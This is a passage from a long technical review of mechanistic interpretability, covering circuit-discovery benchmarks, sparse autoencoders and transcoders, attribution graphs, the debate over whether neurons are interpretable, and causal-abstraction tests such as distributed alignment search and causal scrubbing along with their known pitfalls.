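MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, ranks methods by faithfulness, mostly without a known circuit to compare against. Researchers can develop a method on a public test set, but the leaderboard ranks methods on a private one, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, learned masks and gradient estimates such as EAP-IG performed best. A high rank means that a method's circuits reproduce the model's output well for their size, but it doesn't show that the method can recover a known mechanism.

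A 2025 competition used MIB to look for better ways to find circuits, and three teams entered eight methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies worked particularly well: combining several methods' scores for each edge, and filtering out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable.

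## Into what parts should a network be divided?

Every search method starts from a list of parts. Wang and colleagues chose attention heads and left the MLP layers whole, so their circuit could not explain what those layers do. A single MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and contributes to many unrelated behaviours. A circuit whose nodes are whole layers can show that a layer matters for a behaviour, but not which parts of the layer matter or why.

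Researchers came to doubt that neurons, the obvious smaller unit, were meaningful parts, because so many seemed polysemantic. In one small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If networks store features in superposition, as Olah and colleagues suggested, the meaningful units are directions that each involve many neurons. Much of the field has therefore trained a second network to find these directions and then built circuits from them. In late 2026, one of the researchers behind the original evidence for superposition argued that this extra step had been unnecessary.

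### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy an activation vector x by way of a much wider layer in which few units are active at once:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec f + b′

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Training adjusts the weights to keep the copy x̂ close to x, while a penalty keeps most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Because the autoencoder represents each vector with only a few directions, these directions are often easier to interpret than neurons.

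An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how an MLP layer turns one set of features into the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that an autoencoder feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own non-linearity. A circuit traced through all those neurons is either too large to use or true only for the input being studied.

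A transcoder imitates the layer's computation instead of copying its activations. It reads the MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output, again through a wide layer with few active units. Each transcoder feature reads one direction from the stream and writes another, so an earlier feature s affects a later feature t in a simple way:

direct effect = (activation of s) × (write direction of s · read direction of t)

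The first factor changes with the input, while the second is a fixed property of the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this into the cross-layer transcoder. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A feature in their version reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, ordinary transcoders need a copy of it in each layer, and a cross-layer transcoder needs only one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the features up to that layer:

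ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(k) lists the activations of the features in layer k, and W(k→ℓ) contains the weights with which they write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions plus a sparsity penalty:

penalty = λ × [sum over all features of tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a)]

For each feature, a is its activation and ‖W‖ is the length of all its write weights taken together. The constants λ and c set how heavy the penalty is and how quickly it levels off. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 as its input grows, with tanh(3) at 0.995 and tanh(6) at 0.99999. Doubling the activation of a feature that is already strongly active therefore barely increases the penalty, whereas adding a second strongly active feature roughly doubles it. As a result, the penalty mainly reduces how many features are active.

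### The full and the local replacement model

One can now replace every MLP layer in the network with the transcoder's predictions and leave the attention layers as they were. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model, and they measured how often its top choice for the next token matches the original's. For a small 18-layer language model, the replacement model built with their largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, matched the original on 50% of the test prompts. They used only prompts that the original model completes correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial cases. Errors also build up, because each layer of the replacement model receives the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

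A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining it, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. This model takes its attention patterns and layer-normalisation factors from the original model's run on that prompt. At each layer and position, it also adds the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. The local model therefore reproduces every activation and every logit exactly.

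The exact match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the features are right. Even a useless transcoder would match exactly, because the corrections would make up for its errors. The replacement and the original may still respond differently to changes in the model's internal values. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement under such changes mechanistic faithfulness.

### Computing an attribution graph

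The circuit that comes out of this procedure is an attribution graph, which traces how the local replacement model arrives at one token on one prompt. It has four kinds of node: active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, output logits, and error nodes, which stand for the corrections. With attention and normalisation held fixed, the only non-linear step left is the one inside each feature. The input to a feature is therefore exactly the sum of its incoming edges, and the edge from s to t has the strength

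A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where w adds up every linear path from s to t, including paths through attention heads. A single backward pass from t gives w for all its sources at once.

In an invented example, a "Texas" feature receives input from three nodes. A "Dallas" feature with activation 4 connects to it with a weight of 0.5 and contributes 2.0. A "state" feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6, and an error node contributes 0.4. The total is 3.0, of which the error node supplies 13%. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace that 13% further back.

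A full graph is far too large to look at. Around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

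The last step is manual. Researchers label the features by looking at the text that activates them, then group those with similar roles. For example, on a prompt that asks for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts. Researchers group them together because only the word's first letter, D, matters for this task. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked for every case.

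### Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. The graph contained both routes. In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". In the other, "Dallas" features promoted "Austin" more directly.

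They then tested the graph on the original model. They inhibited groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Transcoder features are never negative in normal use, so this inhibition may put the model in an unnatural state. A second test is more convincing because they predicted a particular new answer. They replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". When the substitute was not a US state, they sometimes had to add its features at greater strength.

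Lindsey and colleagues also studied how a model writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing them and adding a "green" feature changed the prediction for the last word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

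Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as successes and as a biased sample. They add that even these cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The cases show that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt, but not how common it is.

They also warn that some of their checks cannot fail. When they intervene, they hold the changed features at the chosen values up to a certain layer and allow no indirect effects before it, so within that range the effects on other features automatically agree with the graph's direct edges. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, as in the Sacramento test.

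The graphs also don't show why attention heads attend where they do, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original run. On the two-person task, such a graph could show "Mary" reaching the output through the name movers. It would not show why those heads attended to "Mary" rather than "John", which is most of what Wang and colleagues' circuit explains.

### How far to trust the features

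A cross-layer transcoder can also get the number of steps wrong. Suppose an early layer turns A into B and a later layer turns B into C. A feature that detects A can write B into the early layer's output and C directly into the later layer's. No feature for B then has to be active, so the sparsity penalty is lower, and the graph shows A leading straight to C. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. Common sparsity penalties favour this shortcut, which matches the model's behaviour but not its circuit. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models. Researchers outside Anthropic can make such comparisons because several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs for open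 models. One of these tools, Circuit Tracer, used per-layer transcoders in its first release, according to Neuronpedia, a site for exploring such graphs.

Feature labels are another source of error. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" in ordinary text and are both active when the model is asked "What is the color of grass?" The texts that activate them look alike, and both features promote words for green. Inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other has no effect. The second feature turned out to represent green as a numerical colour code. When the model is asked about the code for green, inhibiting this feature changes the answer to the code for blue.

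To test how often labels mislead in this way, Anthropic assembled ten deliberately hard groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the candidates, and its rankings were scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. When it saw only the texts that activate each feature, which are the standard basis for labelling, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Showing it the later features that each candidate connects to and the words each candidate promotes improved the score to 0.355.

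### Two accounts of "greater than"

The greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small must give a war an end year later than its start year, shows how changing the units of analysis changes an explanation. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behaviour to individual MLP neurons. For each neuron, they plotted its effect on the logit of every possible end year, given each possible start year. The neurons shown in the paper lower the logits of years before the start year and raise those of years after it, and the boundary moves as the start year changes. Together, these neurons approximately compare each possible end year with the start year.

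*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability start-up Goodfire, repeats this analysis with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder for GPT-2 small had 589,824 features, 49,152 in each of the 12 layers, with about 79 active at a time. Its token accuracy was 59%, similar to the figure Ameisen and colleagues reported. The researchers computed an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They then took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten most likely answers and plotted each feature's effect over all start years, as the 2023 study had done.

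They found features that clearly concern larger numbers. The one with the most influence on the answer "18" is most active before the later years in passages full of dates, including a date in Roman numerals. But its effects on the logits, and those of several other features, don't look like a comparison:

| Feature | Start years for which it has an effect | End years it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential on "18" | All, with no clear pattern | Mainly above 60, so it can favour 62 after 90 |
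| Narrow range | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| Single year | 11 | Around 11 |
| Reversed | Below 27 | Small numbers |
| Parity | Odd years | Even numbers |

The parity feature is also active between the halves of contrasting pairs, such as "pros and cons", so Goodfire interprets it as an abstract feature for opposition. Other features respond mainly to multiples of five, or to numbers ending in 2 that follow numbers ending in 1. None of these features has a clear counterpart in the 2023 study, and the narrowest look more like entries in a lookup table than steps in a comparison. Goodfire's researchers think they resemble the features that Lindsey and colleagues found when Claude adds two numbers.

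GPT-2 small seems to compare two numbers when its circuit is described in neurons, and to add up many special cases when it is described in transcoder features. But the studies also used different methods. Hanna, Liu and Variengien chose neurons by their effects over many prompts, whereas Goodfire chose features from a single prompt, and its researchers say more prompts might have produced a cleaner circuit. They also measured each feature in isolation, using a technique designed for ordinary transformer parts, which write only once to the residual stream. Many narrow features could still together perform a comparison. Goodfire's study used attribution rather than the interventions of the 2023 study, so it doesn't settle which description fits GPT-2 small better.

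### The case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons for bad reasons. Cammarata works at Goodfire and was a main author on *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues presented the cat-and-car neuron and the car feature that seemed to spread over dog neurons. Cammarata offers the argument as a working hypothesis and begins by withdrawing those two examples as evidence.

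In the superposition account, the network stores "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons can read it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. This was the only such circuit that the *Zoom In* team showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

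Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1, keeping the size and training data the same but improving the architecture in ways meant only to help deep layers learn. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the new versions were. If the original mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, the new versions should have needed more neurons to stop doing so, and they didn't. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller ones had broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

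The evidence from language models used to look much worse. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median score was 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis. An OpenAI project from the same year, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, a recent open model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% remain unexplained. (Neurons in such models can take large negative values as well as large positive ones, and the audit treats the two ends, or poles, separately.)

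These figures depend heavily on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself" as well. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and counts the additions as offshoots of a single job, but a stricter rater might count two or three. Including weak activations also makes a neuron look more varied. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata accepts that the percentages change with such choices and calls them a rough guide. The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the standard of judgement all changed between them.

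Cammarata puts more weight on why concepts share a neuron. If superposition is right, the grouping should be largely arbitrary, because any concepts that don't interfere with each other can share one. If recursive generalisation is right, each new meaning should grow out of an older one. Researchers can check this by following neurons through training, and Cammarata reports that new meanings grew out of older ones wherever they looked, even among the least legible neurons in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1.

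### Goodfire's measurements

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more systematically in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. Cammarata is a co-author, so the test isn't independent.

To find out how many neuron activations matter, they first ablated the weakest 92.2% on each forward pass, and the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by 2.9%. They found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile of their range or below the 3rd. If so, researchers can describe a neuron by its strongest activations and ignore the weak ones, which are the hardest to interpret. But a small rise in average loss can include a large rise on some uncommon task.

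Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations by circuit, meaning the earlier neurons that cause them and the later neurons they affect. Most neurons had only one group, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. For instance, one neuron that represents Colorado has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but say that they have few roles.

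Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Prediction.** Given a description, a model judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. The comparison was with random text, which makes this fairly easy. "American geography" might be good enough to pass for a neuron that responds only to Colorado.
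- **Simulation.** Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions. When simulated activations based on the description took the place of the real ones, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair at most. This test covered strong activations only.
- **Writing.** A model used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

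The simulation result is the most informative of these, because a description that is merely plausible would not repair the model's output.

Neurons also have the practical advantage of being the network's own parts, so an analysis based on them needs no replacement model and has no error nodes. Circuits of neurons can be as sparse and faithful as circuits of autoencoder features, provided researchers measure the neurons themselves and not the MLP layer's output, where the second matrix has already mixed them. Ameisen and colleagues had already observed in 2025 that neurons become easier to interpret at higher activations, and said that their graphs could use neurons in place of transcoder features.

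### The sceptics

*Media Monitor* reports three critical responses, all to the October essay rather than the November study. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the transcoder paper, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field, since researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models.

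The November measurements partly answer Potts, at least for one model, but not Hilton, whose figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%. A neuron's label explains when the neuron fires and perhaps what it promotes, but an explanation of a behaviour also has to show how thousands of neurons work together. Neurons belong to the MLP layers, so even perfect labels would leave the attention heads unexplained.

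Legible neurons don't rule out superposition, either. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas, since a neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons. Conversely, every neuron could have a clear meaning while combinations of neurons carry information that no single neuron reveals. Cammarata's point about the car circuit applies here, because a combination matters to the network only if some later part reads it. But one failed example and the lack of a published second one are weak evidence that such circuits don't exist, since few people have looked for them with current tools. Cammarata told *MIT Technology Review* that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

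## How is an algorithm proposed in advance tested against a network?

A top-down test starts from a proposed algorithm, whereas Wang and colleagues first found the attention heads that matter and then worked out what they do. Researchers change an internal value in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and compare the two outputs. The theory behind this comparison is called causal abstraction.

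### A network that adds three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. A person might add the first two and then the third:

S = x + y

output = S + z

The network may give the right total every time without ever computing S. It could add y and z first, or all three at once. Suppose researchers suspect that a certain group of neurons, L, stores S. They can test this with an interchange intervention:

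1. Run the algorithm on a base input, (1, 2, 3). S is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Take S from a source input, (4, 5, 6), where it is 9, and put it into the base run. The algorithm now outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on both inputs, copy the activations of L from the source run into the base run, and let the rest of the network compute as usual.
4. The network passes if it also outputs 12.

The third step is ordinary activation patching. The algorithm adds an exact prediction of what the patch should do.

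One pair of inputs is not enough, however. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so a network that stores y + z in L would output 1 + 11 = 12 as well. The source (4, 5, 9) tells the two apart:

| What L stores | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |

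There are 1,000 possible inputs and therefore a million pairs of base and source. If the network and the algorithm agree on all of them, and also on the same test for wherever the network stores z, then the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. In general, this relation requires that

translation of (network after an intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention

where the translation turns activations into values of the algorithm's variables.

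Real networks rarely agree with an algorithm on every pair, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = pairs on which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all pairs tested

On a task with two equally common answers, guessing gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.5. To find where a network stores the algorithm's variable S, researchers repeat the test at many locations and keep the one with the highest IIA.

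Geiger and colleagues tried this on a task in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences contained many words like "every", "no" and "not". A model based on BERT, a 2018 transformer, was right 88% of the time, and its internal steps partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. An older type of network scored 46% and showed no such structure. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) later extended the theory and used it to describe many other methods, including path patching and sparse autoencoders.

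### Letting a variable spread over many neurons

A search over groups of neurons assumes that each variable has neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can go wrong in a tiny network. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

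h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂

h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes its first variable from the source, it answers "true". But if h₁ is copied from the source run into the network's base run, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the network answers "false".

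The network keeps the two inputs separate, but along directions at 20° to its neurons. Rotating the activations back by 20° makes the first coordinate exactly x₁. Swapping that coordinate and undoing the rotation gives a sum of 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. Researchers choose a layer and the number of coordinates, k, that a variable may occupy. For each pair of inputs, DAS rotates both sets of activations with a matrix R, swaps the first k coordinates, and rotates back:

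h(new) = R⁻¹ [first k coordinates of R h(source), other coordinates of R h(base)]

The network finishes its run from there. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction, while the network's weights stay fixed. A later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to use for each variable.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and must say whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60. (These are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs.)

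They also applied DAS to a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. The algorithm had one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". IIA was again 1.00. They then trained a second rotation inside the coordinates that supposedly stored the relation between the words, and it separated them almost perfectly into the identity of one word and the identity of the other. The model had stored the two words at that point, not the relation between them. The same check on the matching task found no stored identities. An IIA of 1.00 therefore doesn't show that the description of what a variable holds is correct. It also doesn't rule out rival algorithms, since several can align with the same network, a problem that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*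 (2025) examines.

DAS is a more lenient test than an interchange at a location fixed in advance, because it trains R to make the test succeed. To test the effect of this, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. It could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could in networks whose hidden layers were far larger than the 16-number input. They took this to confirm that DAS cannot create entirely new behaviour from random structure, but the result also shows that a large enough random network can partly pass the test.

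### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) makes all the replacements that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is right, whereas an interchange intervention changes a variable and is expected to produce a new answer.

In the adder, S is 3 for both the input (1, 2, 3) and the input (0, 3, 8). If L stores only S, replacing L's activations on the first input with those from the second should leave the network's output at 6. Any part that the hypothesis leaves out can take its activations from a random input.

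The procedure makes all these replacements in one run, working backwards from the output. For each part in the hypothesis, it draws a random input on which the corresponding variable has the same value, then repeats this for the parts that feed into that part. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, applied this test to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Its hypothesis was that three heads supply the answer: two check that the string begins with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The hypothesis recovered 88% of performance with added detail on how the first two heads get their information, 84% with added detail on the third head instead, and 72% with both. The score fell because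 each added detail permits more replacements. The test of the full hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run.

They also tested the standard account of induction heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers, using text where such heads are likely to help. The account recovered only 35%. The score rose to 86% after they revised the account to let the heads match three tokens in a row instead of one and to include more routes for information.

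Of these methods, causal scrubbing tests most strictly whether a hypothesis leaves anything out, because it randomises everything the hypothesis doesn't mention. It is weaker at testing what the parts mean, because it can't tell which of two features a part detects if they always occur together in the data. A hypothesis can also score too well by omitting parts that work against the right answer, like the negative name movers in the two-person task, because scrubbing disables them and the gain can hide a loss elsewhere. It also can't test a feature that varies continuously, because it swaps activations only between inputs with exactly equal values.

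Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, later wrote that the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research a few months afterwards. He thought few others adopted the method partly because it makes explanations look bad, and that they deserve to look bad. Another researcher replied that similar tests had largely confirmed explanations of toy models that do modular arithmetic. A few months after publication, one of the authors also admitted that the percentages are hard to interpret.

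### The subspace illusion

DAS and similar methods patch a direction or a subspace, not a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the network does not normally use. If a is the source activation, b is the base activation and v is a direction of length 1, patching along v gives

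new activation = b + [v · (a − b)] v

Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, and only the second affects later layers. The base activation is (0, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0). The first number is causally disconnected, because it differs between the inputs but has no effect on later layers. The second is dormant, because it could change the output but is the same on both inputs. Copying the whole source activation has no effect, since the second number stays at 0. Patching only along v = (0.71, 0.71), the direction halfway between the two, gives a different result. The activations differ by 0.71 along v, so the patched activation is 0.71v, or about (0.5, 0.5). This changes the second number and therefore the output, although the component plays no part in the behaviour.

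MLP layers offer many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 small, a matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on the stream. On the two-person task, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of the names, though the layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that patching this direction had an effect of 46.7%, compared with −8% for patching the whole layer.

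Makelov and colleagues consider subspace patching less prone to the illusion when it is applied to the residual stream. They also used DAS to find a direction for the same information there, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the known circuit.

Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024. Geiger also co-wrote the final version of the paper they were answering. According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they argued that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers do not use, because earlier layers need not write a feature in exactly the direction that later layers read. Using such directions therefore does not by itself make a patch wrong. This is a fair objection to treating every disconnected direction as a sign of an illusion, but it doesn't explain how part of an activation could have a large effect when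 the whole has almost none.

Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a general explanation for such cases. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each number. For small changes,

effect of patching along v ≈ (v · Δ)(v · w)

When an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part separately sum to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. For example, if the activations on two inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the output is the activation's dot product with w = (1, 1), patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching along the single direction with the largest effect, which lies halfway between Δ and w, has an effect of 1.21, and patching the remainder has an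 effect of −0.21. That direction has a larger effect than (1, 0), the direction in which the activations differ, but it doesn't isolate the variable any better.

DAS tends to select such directions because its usual training objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding it for making the answer more probable. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, its score is typically two to three times that of patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect in 14 models just before the output, where copying the whole vector reproduces the source answer exactly. On almost all tasks, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than copying the whole vector. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of the source input. Researchers should therefore report the effect of patching the whole activation alongside that of a learned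 part, and not treat a larger learned effect as stronger evidence.

### Maps that do the network's work

The rotation in DAS is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without the restriction to linear maps, almost any network matches almost any algorithm.

The adder shows why. Suppose each input produces distinct activations. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the source input as (4, 5, 6), add 4 and 5 itself, and place the result in a coordinate labelled S. After the swap, the coordinates contain S = 9 and z = 3. The inverse map only has to convert these values into activations from which the network outputs 12. The network therefore passes the test without ever adding the first two numbers.

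The proof assumes that no layer loses information about the input and that every output is reachable from every layer. It also assumes that the possible inputs are countable (as texts are), that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable in practice, but their experiments dropped the last one by using networks that cannot do the task. They used the two-person task and an algorithm with one internal variable for the order of the names. With a non-linear map, Pythia language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100%. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

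Even if a perfect map provably exists, it may not be possible to learn it from limited data and use it on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, IIA was low. Testing on new names, objects or sentence types is therefore a useful safeguard, though their non-linear maps did work on unseen examples in other experiments.

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do store some information this way. A test limited to linear maps could miss a variable stored non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues suggest weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, but they know of no principled way to set the balance. *Validating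 Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) adds three safeguards that reduce the problem but do not eliminate it: giving each variable a separate set of parts, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once.

### Linear maps can fail too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter and colleagues, November 2026) showed that even linear maps can match a network to an algorithm it does not use. For example, suppose a language model correctly chooses "is" after "key" and "are" after "keys". Adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections would not change the model's behaviour. But a patch along a direction halfway between this neuron's direction and the one that controls the verb can turn a difference in gender into a difference in number. An interchange test would then wrongly support the algorithm "use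 'is' after a man and 'are' after a woman".

This kind of match needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and the model may use both for unrelated purposes. It needs neither the disconnected direction nor the dormant one that Makelov and colleagues' illusion requires. Sutter and colleagues found such a match in Pythia-1B without adding any neurons. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two coordinates. Rotations alone worked less well, but Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also fail in this way under stricter conditions.

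Their second case involves a plausible algorithm, unlike the gender algorithm, which nobody would seriously propose. To add two-digit numbers, a model might store whether to carry a one. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. Replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's changes the algorithm's answer to 81. Earlier work with rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right. Using the slightly more flexible map seemed to reveal it.

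Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map used. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs those dimensions for addition. The researchers concede that other parts of the model may have compensated. But in further tests, they took the direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one and used it to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which no carry would do.

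They also plotted how the output changed as they moved the activations within these two dimensions. In both suspect cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, which the model does compute, the two directions could be the same.

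## Do the two approaches reach the same explanation?

If researchers who start from a network's parts and researchers who start from an algorithm independently reach the same explanation, their agreement is better evidence than either group could offer alone. Addition is a good behaviour for checking this. It has a right answer, people know several ways to do it, and since 2024 several teams have studied how language models add, some of them in the same models. One team concluded that the models use no coherent algorithm, and another that they use trigonometry.

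### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) worked from the bottom up. They gave four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) short problems such as "226 − 68 =". These models treat each number in this range as one token, so they must produce the whole answer in a single step. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model compute the answer. In Llama3-8B, this circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four basic operations.

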